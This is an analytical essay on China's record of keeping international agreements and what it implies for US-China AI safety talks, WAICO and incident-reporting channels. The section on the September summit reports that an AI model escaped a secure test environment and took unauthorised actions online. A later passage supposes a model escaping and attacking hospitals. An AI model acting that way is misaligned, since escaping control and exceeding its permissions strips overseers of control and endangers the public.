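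China's support for the two UN resolutions on AI in 2024 is also good evidence that its position has stayed consistent, but almost no evidence that it keeps its commitments, because neither resolution is binding.

China's cooperation varied greatly in 2024 under the same leader. In nine months, China co-sponsored an American resolution, held AI talks in Geneva, declined to join a statement in Seoul, suspended arms control talks and agreed with Biden on nuclear weapons. A government could not have predicted that sequence just from knowing that Xi would remain in power.

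### Are modest channels worth having?

Prescott is the harshest critic of the September summit, arguing that Trump, Xi and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action" while the dangers were becoming obvious. In the same week, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them escaped a secure testing environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Prescott also suspects that the incident channel may be little more than an agreement between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier to answer each other's calls.

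If he is right about the phones, the channel depends on two people keeping their jobs. A new American president would almost certainly replace Bessent, and the 2027 party congress could bring a new vice-premier. In that case, Chinese stability would not be enough to make an agreement durable, whereas an office with staff on duty would survive changes on both sides.

Prescott mostly criticizes Trump, who had rejected international control of AI at the UN two days before the White House meeting. But Prescott doesn't argue that Trump refused a serious deal that China was ready to make. China's published texts don't show that it asked for anything more binding than the United States offered.

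Others think such agreements begin with small steps. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy alone (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, likewise call for the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need it.

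The defenders have a good point that talks should begin before a crisis. American officials who have never spoken with their Chinese counterparts are unlikely to trust a sudden warning that a Chinese model has escaped and is attacking American hospitals. They would first have to decide whether the message was genuine and whether Beijing was using it to disguise a deliberate attack. Regular conversations about minor incidents could give them some basis for judging.

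But a habit requires repetition, and the two governments have held only one AI dialogue under Biden, in Geneva, and one under Trump. The Geneva talks also began with good intentions and stopped after one session. Wang's argument will look much stronger if officials have met three or four times by the end of 2027 and a Chinese agency has passed on a warning that embarrassed it. So far the summits have produced little, as critics say, though their defenders are right that refusing to talk would have produced less.

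### Can China break promises this vague?

China could easily break a promise to hold a meeting, but everyone would see if officials didn't meet by the agreed date. China has kept such promises fairly well, attending the meeting in Geneva and another in 2026. The main exception is its suspension of arms control talks, which outsiders could also see.

The incident channel is harder to judge. According to Prescott, AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models behaved unexpectedly. No government will report all of them, so the threshold the two sides set for reporting matters a great deal. If a model at a Chinese laboratory did what OpenAI's had done in September and Beijing didn't report it, China could say the incident wasn't serious enough, and there would be no agreed text to disprove that. The United States could use the same excuse for its own incidents.

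A stronger agreement might require each government to report, within three days, any case in which a model gained access to computers outside its developer's control. It could name the offices that send and receive the reports. This promise would be specific enough that China could clearly break it, so keeping it would be some evidence that China is a reliable partner.

It would be almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether China had broken the statements on nuclear weapons and military AI, because a violation would take place inside a secret command system. If a violation became visible because a machine had started a war, the damage to China's reputation would matter little compared with the war itself.

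A clean record on such promises is weak evidence that China is reliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a foreign government thinks China is equally likely to be a reliable partner that never breaks its word or an unreliable one with a 30% chance of breaking a given promise within two years. If outsiders notice only one breach in ten, two years without a visible breach should raise the government's confidence that China is reliable from 50% to about 51%. If they noticed every breach, it would rise to about 59%. The Lima statement has now lasted two years, but on these assumptions that gives China's partners almost no evidence of its reliability.

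A written agreement between the two militaries could be more informative. China's list of September results includes a promise to conclude a memorandum with the American military on crisis communication and prevention. If the memorandum sets out who must call whom, and how quickly, an unanswered call would be a clear breach. But the two militaries have agreed only to conclude it "as soon as possible", so this promise also has no deadline.

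## China's record on other international agreements under Xi

China's promises on AI are recent and vague, so older agreements are a better guide to whether it keeps its word. A useful test case needs an obligation specific enough to break, a due date after Xi took power in 2012, and at least some measurements from outside the Chinese government. Six cases come close to meeting these conditions, and they include promises China kept, partly kept and broke. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often China complies overall. They probably make China look worse than a full list of its agreements would, because disputes attract more attention than routine compliance.

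### Commercial hacking

In September 2015, Xi and Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Each could still spy on the other for national security. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* describes the pressure that led to the pledge. The United States had indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking in 2014, and by the summer of 2015 it seemed ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent one of the party's highest-ranking officials to negotiate.

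Chinese hacking did fall. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Segal and Laskai report that active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had no commercial reason to play down the threat.

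According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), however, this decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama spoke, so the pledge can't have started it. FireEye credited Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The pledge may still have helped keep the numbers low, since Lawfare notes that they fell below ten a month only in the autumn of 2015. Even then, 13 of the groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

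By 2018, American officials thought China had broken its pledge. William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said the agreement had produced only a "lull", according to Defense One's *China Is Still Stealing America’s Business Secrets, US Officials Say* (2018). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found China clearly or probably in breach of its pledges to the United States, Australia and Germany, according to Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* Much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled and harder to catch.

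Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and won diplomatic credit for a reorganisation it had already planned. Or it may have meant to comply until Trump's tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain. The second explanation would mean that a change of president in Washington helped end Chinese compliance. But an American indictment dates one theft, from the satellite-positioning company Trimble, to the months just after the pledge, a year before Trump took office. The prosecutors didn't accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, so the case doesn't settle which explanation is right.

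China denies all of this. When American prosecutors charged two more Chinese citizens in December 2018, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets (Fox Business' *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment*). In 2025 the ministry rejected further charges and called the United States the world's leading "hacking empire" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals*).

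The wording of the pledge makes the denial hard to disprove. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found fairly limited evidence of Chinese hacking that blatantly violated the pledge. Stolen navigation software could serve an airline or an air force, and a government that pays contractors without asking what they do can say it didn't "knowingly" support theft. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, suggests the word "knowingly" may even have encouraged China to make its operations easier to deny.

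China probably broke the pledge, though most of the evidence comes from governments and companies on the other side. The leader who made the pledge was still in power at the time.

### The 2020 trade deal

The Phase One trade agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, is much easier to score because it contained dollar figures. China promised to buy $502.4 billion of certain American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, counted $288.8 billion of purchases, which was 57% of the target and $13.6 billion less than China would have bought at the 2017 rate.

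| What China promised to buy | Share of the target it bought |
|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% |
| Manufactured goods | 59% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |

The pandemic explains much of the shortfall. Travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China, and it fell by 90% in 2020. Some targets were unrealistic anyway, and American energy companies reportedly warned the White House before the signing that they couldn't produce enough to meet the energy targets. Boeing had stopped making its 737 MAX after two crashes, but China could have earned credit by ordering aircraft for later delivery, and it had announced no new orders by the end of 2021.

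China's State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) maintains that China "scrupulously honored" the deal. It blames the pandemic, congested American ports and uncompetitive American prices, and accuses Washington of undermining the agreement with export controls and sanctions. It also points out that China could have withdrawn or asked for relief under force majeure but did neither, and that Chinese imports from the United States grew 10.1% in 2020 and 31.9% in 2021. Those figures are compatible with Bown's because they measure growth from 2019, when the trade war had already cut American sales, whereas China had promised to reach a fixed total.

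China did better on the parts of the agreement that its government could carry out itself by changing rules than on purchases of goods such as soybeans, which required thousands of companies to pay high prices. It amended its patent and copyright laws, opened more of its financial sector to foreign firms and removed some barriers to American food. Bown thinks these commitments are worth keeping, although they brought no immediate rise in American financial exports or royalties.

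The two governments still disagree about whether China fulfilled the deal. In October 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into the question (USTR, 2025). China's Ministry of Commerce has since repeated that China did fulfill it, and has threatened to respond if the investigation leads to new tariffs.

### The gas that came back

CFC-11, a chemical once common in foam insulation, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty, required every country to stop producing it by 2010. China reported that it had done so.

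Scientists then noticed that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan picked up plumes of the gas, and researchers used weather data to trace them back, mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Estimates in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American government's atmospheric agency, show the rise and fall:

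| Period | Yearly CFC-11 emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|
| 2008 to 2012 | 7,200 tonnes |
| 2014 to 2017 | 15,000 tonnes |
| 2019 | 5,000 tonnes |

Some emissions were legal throughout, because old foam slowly leaks gas made before the ban, but these leaks can't easily explain a doubling. Two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other a usual by-product, also rose and fell over these years, which suggests that factories had restarted production.

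Chinese officials admitted that inspectors had found some illegal production, but said it was too small to explain the scientists' figures. They blamed small, secretive businesses, and cited their inspections and closures as proof that China took the treaty seriously. Their account is plausible, at least about who was responsible. The government had little reason to want CFC-11, but foam makers liked it because it was cheap. In 2018 an environmental group reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used it.

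China failed to enforce its promise for several years, then fixed the problem quickly after scientists made it public. Exposure may not fully explain the fix, because production seems to have started falling in 2017 or 2018, possibly before the first announcement in May 2018. NOAA credits the monitoring networks with drawing attention to the breach.

Enforcement of the wider treaty remains uneven. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11. This doesn't prove a breach, because factories may still use it to make other chemicals. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that eastern China's emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas covered by a newer part of the treaty, fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023.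 Global emissions were still higher than governments' commitments implied.

### Climate

China compares most favorably with the United States on climate policy. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and reports on its progress, and there is no penalty for missing the target. China has stayed in the agreement throughout, while the United States left in November 2020 under Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under Biden and left again in January 2026 under Trump.

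China has also met some of its targets early. In 2009, under Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao, it promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40% to 45% from the 2005 level by 2020. The government reported a cut of about 48%. In 2020, Xi promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, and China passed that figure in July 2024.

The Chinese government presents this record as that of a responsible power that keeps its word. In September 2025, when Xi announced a new target of cutting emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035, he remarked that some countries were moving in the opposite direction.

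But these promises were fairly easy to keep. A growing economy usually becomes more efficient, and Chinese companies dominate the world's production of solar panels, so installing more of them at home was good industrial policy. China has done worse where its climate promises conflicted with other goals. Xi said in 2021 that China would strictly control new coal power, but in 2024 it began building more coal plants than in any year for almost a decade. By the end of that year, it was also well behind on its domestic plan to cut emissions per unit of output by 18% between 2020 and 2025.

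China's climate diplomacy has been less steady than its climate policy. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. It resumed them about three months later and kept its Paris targets throughout. China also suspended arms control talks with the United States over Taiwan in 2024, so partners can expect disputes over Taiwan to interrupt talks more readily than they change China's domestic policies.

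By 2024, American emissions were about a fifth below their 2005 level, and they had fallen under presidents of both parties. So leaving an agreement doesn't always reverse what it was meant to achieve. But a country that wanted a long-term partner on climate would still have been right to prefer China.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electric cars and missiles, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Its export controls on them have mostly involved threats and bargains.

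In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. On October 9 it added five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The new rules also required case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses, so they could have slowed the American AI industry.

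Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on October 30. On November 7, China suspended the October rules for a year (Chen and Woo, 2025), only 29 days after announcing them. In return, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended American export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms, and, according to Fortune (2025), dropped the threatened tariff.

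China's suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end on November 10, 2026. The day before, the commerce ministry extended it to January 10, 2027, in a short statement with no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Later that month, the ministry also extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until January 27. The April licences are still in force (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)), as is a ban on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to the American military.

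China's commerce ministry said in October 2025 that the controls protected national security, weren't a ban and followed a series of new American restrictions. A researcher at a Chinese government institute called the latest suspension "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, describes the same conduct as a way to keep the controls ready for use as a weapon. The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat is only useful in a negotiation if China can both carry it out and call it off.

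Xi's long tenure didn't prevent a fast reversal. China announced one of its most ambitious trade measures in years and shelved it within a month, even though its leader and aims hadn't changed. A company planning production that October couldn't have known which magnets it could buy in December.

Outsiders could have foreseen some of this. China had already restricted rare earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, although it denied imposing an embargo. The October rules came ten days after Washington issued the Affiliates Rule and closely resembled it. Once both sides had something to trade, a mutual suspension was a reasonable guess. It was much harder to predict how far the October rules would reach or that the extension would last only two months.

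As far as the public record shows, China kept its promise to suspend the October rules for a year. This is some evidence of reliability, because the rules gave China real power over the United States. But each side could immediately punish the other by restoring its own restrictions, so China had little reason to break its promise.

### The South China Sea ruling

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The convention gives coastal states rights over nearby waters and lets a tribunal settle some disputes. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China, which claims most of the South China Sea. On July 12, 2016, the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources there beyond what the convention allows. It also found that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal.

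China called the ruling "null and void". It argues that the case was really about who owns the islands and where maritime borders lie. The convention doesn't cover the ownership of land, and in 2006 China had opted out of compulsory rulings on maritime borders. China also says that the Philippines had agreed to settle the dispute through negotiation. These arguments aren't absurd, but under the convention a tribunal decides disputes about its own jurisdiction, and this one had considered China's objections and rejected most of them. A tribunal's rulings bind both sides, even if one refuses to take part.

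China's conduct since the ruling has depended on its relations with Manila. A few months later, it let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, made a friendly visit to Beijing. As relations worsened under his successor, Chinese coast guard ships fired water cannon at Philippine vessels, and in September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at the shoal.

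China's rejection of the ruling was predictable, since it had refused to take part in the case and had published its objections in December 2014. The policy didn't depend on Xi either, because China had opted out of border rulings and sent the UN its map of the claim under Hu. China's position was very consistent and predictable, but China still didn't do what it was legally bound to do.

When Xi and Obama announced the hacking pledge at a press conference, Xi also said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By the end of 2016, satellite pictures showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven of the artificial islands China had built there. China replied that these were defensive installations on its own territory.

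Other great powers have rejected international rulings too. The United States ignored a 1986 judgment against its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and it has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. But China doesn't reject every ruling it loses. Bown notes that it began to comply with a 2019 World Trade Organization ruling on its grain import quotas, after which its imports of corn and wheat rose sharply. Buying more grain was a smaller concession than giving up claims in the South China Sea, which China regards as part of its territory.

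### What predicted compliance

| Case | Did compliance suit China's leaders? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking pledge | While it faced sanctions | Only partly, and often late | Fewer attacks, then probable breach |
| Trade purchases | Partly | Yes | 57% of the target |
| CFC-11 ban | Yes, but not some local firms | Yes, after several years | Breach, then recovery |
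| Wind and solar target | Yes | Yes | Met about six years early |
| Rare-earth suspension | Yes, while the US reciprocated | Mostly | Kept for a year, then extended |
| South China Sea ruling | No | Yes | Open rejection |

Self-interest is the explanation that best fits these results. China's main interests were public in advance, so the explanation doesn't rely on hindsight, which can make almost any result look like self-interest. China had claimed the South China Sea islands for decades. In May 2015, four months before the hacking pledge, it published *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan to catch up in many of the technologies that its hackers had been stealing. Anyone who had read the plan had good reason to doubt that the thefts would stop for long.

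Outside monitoring helped most with CFC-11, where leaders in Beijing had little interest in protecting the offenders. It did not make China comply with the South China Sea ruling, even though China's defiance was visible in satellite images and to journalists. Monthly trade figures didn't make China buy more American goods either. Monitoring therefore seems to work when the central government is careless or poorly informed about what its companies are doing, and much less well when it has decided not to comply.

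Pressure produced quick results in the hacking case, but they didn't last. The rare-earth suspension is only about 13 months old, so it is too early to tell whether it will last, although the United States still has a concession it could withdraw. American pressure over the trade deal achieved little, partly because Trump had left most of his tariffs in place and so had less to offer.

Leadership continuity explains none of the differences, because Xi was in charge in every case. His long tenure could still have made China more reliable overall, but the few promises that carried over from one Chinese leader to the next don't suggest that it did. China agreed to large tariff cuts when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 under Jiang Zemin, and according to the State Council Information Office, it finished making them by 2010 under Hu. Hu made an emissions promise in 2009 that came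 due under Xi, and Xi kept it. The hacking pledge was made under Xi and probably failed while he was still in power.

### Which cases resemble AI

The hacking pledge is the closest match to an agreement on dangerous AI. Both concern secret computer work that governments may assign to contractors or companies, with tools that can have civilian and military uses. AI would be even harder to monitor in one respect. Hackers leave traces on their victims' networks, which is how FireEye could count break-ins, but if a laboratory secretly trains a forbidden model, there is no victim to investigate until someone uses it.

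The CFC-11 case is a good analogy for a different danger, that a Chinese company breaks an AI agreement without Beijing's knowledge. If the leadership wanted the agreement to work, evidence from abroad might lead to a quick crackdown, as it seems to have done with the foam makers. But monitoring stations in other countries could detect CFC-11 because it drifted to them, which a model's weights wouldn't do. Even then, scientists took about five years to announce that emissions had risen, and an AI company could train several generations of models in that time.

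Satellites and power records can reveal large data centres, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so a limit on their size might be roughly as easy to check as a promise to build solar farms. Outsiders would still struggle to learn what the computers inside were doing. A promise to report accidents or to keep humans in control of weapons would be about as hard to check as the hacking pledge.

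Deals on chips are more like the rare-earth truce. If the United States agreed to sell China certain chips in return for minerals, each side would notice fairly soon if the other stopped deliveries, and could retaliate. China's partners could expect such a deal to last while both sides gained from it, but they would have little assurance that it would continue past its next expiry date.

China's conduct in the South China Sea is a warning for any AI agreement that touches Taiwan or the party's hold on power. If China had promised to let foreign inspectors examine its most capable models, and they asked to see one that its army was using to plan a blockade of Taiwan, China would probably refuse, judging by its record under Xi. It would probably also argue on legal grounds that it had never agreed to that inspection.

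## How China acted on Western reversals and how other countries responded

If self-interest explains much of China's record on older agreements, it may explain its AI diplomacy too. Critics think Beijing took up global AI governance mainly because the West was abandoning it. If they are right, China's main moves should follow Western reversals, contain ideas it hadn't promoted before and require very little sacrifice.

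### Three moves and their dates

| China's move | Nearby Western events | Was the content older? | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 18, 2023 | Washington tightened chip controls the day before, and the Bletchley summit was two weeks away | Mostly | Almost none |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan and WAICO proposal, July 26, 2025 | Trump's administration published its AI plan on July 23 | Mostly, except for WAICO | Little |
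| Signing of the WAICO agreement, July 16, 2026 | No new reversal | China had proposed WAICO a year earlier | A headquarters and aid programmes, at an unpublished price |

Xi announced China's AI principles in October 2023 at a forum marking the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road programme. There was no Western retreat to exploit at the time. Biden was about to sign his executive order on AI, and Britain had already invited China to the Bletchley summit. Xi may have wanted to publish the principles before the summit produced its own, but China had planned the forum for other reasons. Most of their content was also older. China had sent the UN a position paper on military AI in 2021 and another on AI ethics in 2022.

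The three-day gap between the American and Chinese AI plans in July 2025 looks more suspicious. Davutoğlu thinks it was no coincidence and reflects a struggle over who defines the rules. But both dates have ordinary explanations. In January 2025, Trump gave officials 180 days to write an AI plan, and Shanghai holds its AI conference every July. Chinese officials can't have drafted and approved a thirteen-point plan in three days, although they may have sharpened the speeches that went with it.

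A better comparison is with the American change of course in early 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order in January and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in February. China had already offered to help developing countries with AI while Biden was president. It sponsored a UN resolution on the subject in July 2024 and published an action plan that September. *From solo to symphony* (2026), an article in the state magazine China Today, presents these documents as steps in a three-year process from the 2023 Initiative to WAICO.

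That account probably overstates how much China planned in advance, because the earlier documents didn't propose an organisation led by China and outside the UN. China first proposed one five months after the Paris summit. So the American retreat may have changed how China pursued aims it already had.

China might have proposed WAICO because Washington had left a gap or because China finally had AI that other countries wanted. The dates fit both explanations equally well, since DeepSeek released the model that restored China's confidence on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration.

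By July 2026, the timing of China's moves had little to do with Western reversals. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a crowded six weeks in which G7 leaders met AI executives in France, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue in Geneva, and China prepared for its conference in Shanghai. Western governments were still active on AI that summer. China signed the WAICO agreement the day before its conference opened, a date that suited it as host.

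The charge of opportunism is more plausible when judged on cost, but a low cost would also fit a sincere government that is careful with money, and most diplomatic initiatives are cheap whatever their motive. If each of the 5,000 training places Xi promised cost $20,000, which is a generous guess, the programme would cost $100 million over five years, or $20 million a year. That is about 0.01% of the value of China's core AI industries, which were worth about $175 billion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

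Xi gave AI safety more attention after the United States stopped pressing other countries about it, even though China could have saved itself some trouble by dropping the subject too. This is only modest evidence against pure opportunism, because talking about safety is much easier than enforcing it.

### Who founded WAICO

Wang Yi signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement for China at a ceremony in Shanghai, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. China's proposal had made little visible progress until then. Stan (2026) noted in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced before the signing that it would join.

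SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 29 original WAICO signatories and eight later ones in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The later eight signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on July 16, 2026 | Signed on July 30 or 31 |
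|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus, with Russia | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

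The regional totals match those in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). One name is in doubt because SESEC lists Congo (Brazzaville), while ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* lists the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo. Xinhua reported that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by November 9, one more than in July.

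According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its job is to promote cooperation on AI and global governance of it, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua gave three priorities for its work:

- Train people and share technology so that developing countries benefit from AI, which is the top priority.
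- Match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source projects together.
- Support the UN's role in AI governance, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

The agreement includes clauses on WAICO's structure, decisions and membership. But the official accounts of the signing and ratification don't give the voting rule, the budget, each member's contribution or who will run the secretariat. These details will determine how much control China has. If each of the 38 members has one vote and a simple majority decides, China needs 19 others to vote with it. If decisions need unanimous consent, China can block any of them, but so can every other member, including small ones such as Lesotho. If votes depend on contributions, China might be able to decide most things alone.

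China was much more open about this in an earlier project, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which lends money for infrastructure such as roads and power plants. Xi proposed the bank in 2013, and it opened in January 2016. Its published rules give China a little over a quarter of the votes. The biggest decisions need three-quarters, so China can veto them, and every government that joined knew it. Britain, France and Germany were among the 57 founding members, whereas no major Western democracy has joined WAICO.

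WAICO also exists mainly on paper so far. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on November 9 that China was the first country to ratify the agreement, and that this showed its commitment to setting up the organisation. Xinhua reported that the legislature removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, at the same session that ratified the agreement. His ministry shapes much of China's AI industry, so WAICO's members may have to deal with new people there before the organisation has run its first programme.

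In its July account of WAICO's priorities, Xinhua also assured members that joining wouldn't place unnecessary constraints on their AI development or affect their cooperation with other countries. That makes WAICO attractive to join but almost useless for judging how reliably China keeps its commitments, because if the agreement requires little of its members, China will have few obligations to break.

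### Competitive regime creation

*Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, describes two options for governments that dislike an international institution and can't change it from the inside. They can take the issue to another existing body that suits them better (*regime shifting*), or they can set up a new body to challenge the old one (*competitive regime creation*). Either move also puts pressure on the original institution to reform, because its unhappy members can now go elsewhere.

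Democracies also create competing institutions. Germany and several other governments thought the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to wind and solar power, so they helped found the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. Calling WAICO a case of competitive regime creation therefore doesn't imply that China is acting in bad faith.

It isn't clear which institution WAICO competes with, though. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a Caixin report, describes a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But China supports the UN's Global Dialogue, and it proposed WAICO a month before the General Assembly formally created that dialogue. WAICO therefore can't have begun as a rival to an existing forum, although China knew that UN members had agreed in 2024 to hold the dialogue.

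The theory fits better if WAICO's rivals are the Western-led groups. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence began as a G7 project, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, now hosts it. The partnership has more than 40 members, but China isn't one of them. China couldn't reform that institution from within, so it had a reason to build another.

China gives a different account. Xi said in Shanghai that WAICO answers "the call of the Global South", meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. There is decent evidence that such a call exists:

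- South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the emerging framework for AI governance has pushed many developing countries' priorities to the margins. The South Centre is an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, and China belongs to it.
- More than 1,500 governments and groups sent views to the UN's dialogue. According to Graylin and colleagues, most groups outside government put safety first, while governments gave priority to building up their own AI skills and resources.

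Neither piece of evidence shows that developing countries wanted WAICO in particular. The South Centre praised India's AI summit and recommended doing more through the UN's panel and dialogue. A UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in September 2024, and Guterres promoted the idea again in Geneva in July 2026. The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, which is close to what China says WAICO will provide. China could have offered its training places and equipment through the UN and backed the fund diplomatically. It chose instead to build an organisation headquartered in Shanghai, which is the best reason to think it was partly seeking influence.

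Some Chinese commentators acknowledge this openly. *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, calls the proposal "a geopolitical signal". India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* similarly describes China as a country that wants to be the architect of AI governance.

Guterres takes a friendlier view, calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. But he needs China's support for the UN's own programmes, so he had little reason to criticise WAICO at a Chinese event. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to be a rival institution but that it will be a useful addition in practice, which seems about right. He recommends that the United States and its allies seek observer status and take part in technical work rather than boycott it.

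### Is Beijing waiting for Washington?

Long tenure lets a government wait. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders are strengthening their position for a long competition with the United States rather than seeking breakthroughs with Trump. Xi will probably outlast Trump in office, so he has little reason to make a large concession to a president whose successor might not reciprocate.

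Before the September 2026 summit, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia told readers that Trump's interest in AI talks was a tactic for the congressional elections, according to Asia Times (2026). Chen made forecasts that we can now check. He expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on chips. He also expected that after the vote Washington would be more open about wanting to contain China.

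The first forecast was close, since the summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel but did not define an incident. The forecast about what would follow the election was half right. The Commerce Department did tighten chip controls again in November, but Trump also met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. Chen is obviously biased, but his forecasts suggest that a reasonably informed observer in China could predict American policy fairly well even as it changed.

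Each government suspects the other of playing for time. The same Asia Times article quotes a July commentary in the Global Times arguing that Washington no longer hopes to defeat China in a single move and is trying to prolong its lead.

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai suggest that Beijing may be less patient than it seems. His Chinese contacts made specific requests, most often that the United States remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several also volunteered support for an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Graylin doesn't think this fear is unreasonable, because he sees no political coalition in Washington that could sustain a technical deal with China.

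Their doubts support the part of the popular claim about the United States. They don't make China more reliable, and they may make it harder to deal with. A government that expects its partner to change course will offer only what it is willing to lose. If both sides expect this of each other, they will keep signing small agreements that neither minds breaking.

The sceptics Graylin describes go further, arguing that Beijing would give up little by doing everything it has offered, while Washington would give up a great deal by granting Beijing's requests. Graylin accepts their view of China's motives but not their conclusion. He thinks an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present and gives each side something new to check. He cites a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their warships, even though both expected to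 remain enemies.

### What joining WAICO tells us about trust

China's supporters can point to the 38 governments that chose to join the China-led AI group. Membership has grown quickly and includes large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. But few members have much AI capacity of their own. Apart from China, only Malaysia, Brazil and Russia rank in the top 30 of a British index of national AI capacity, at 24th, 25th and 29th, according to The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*.

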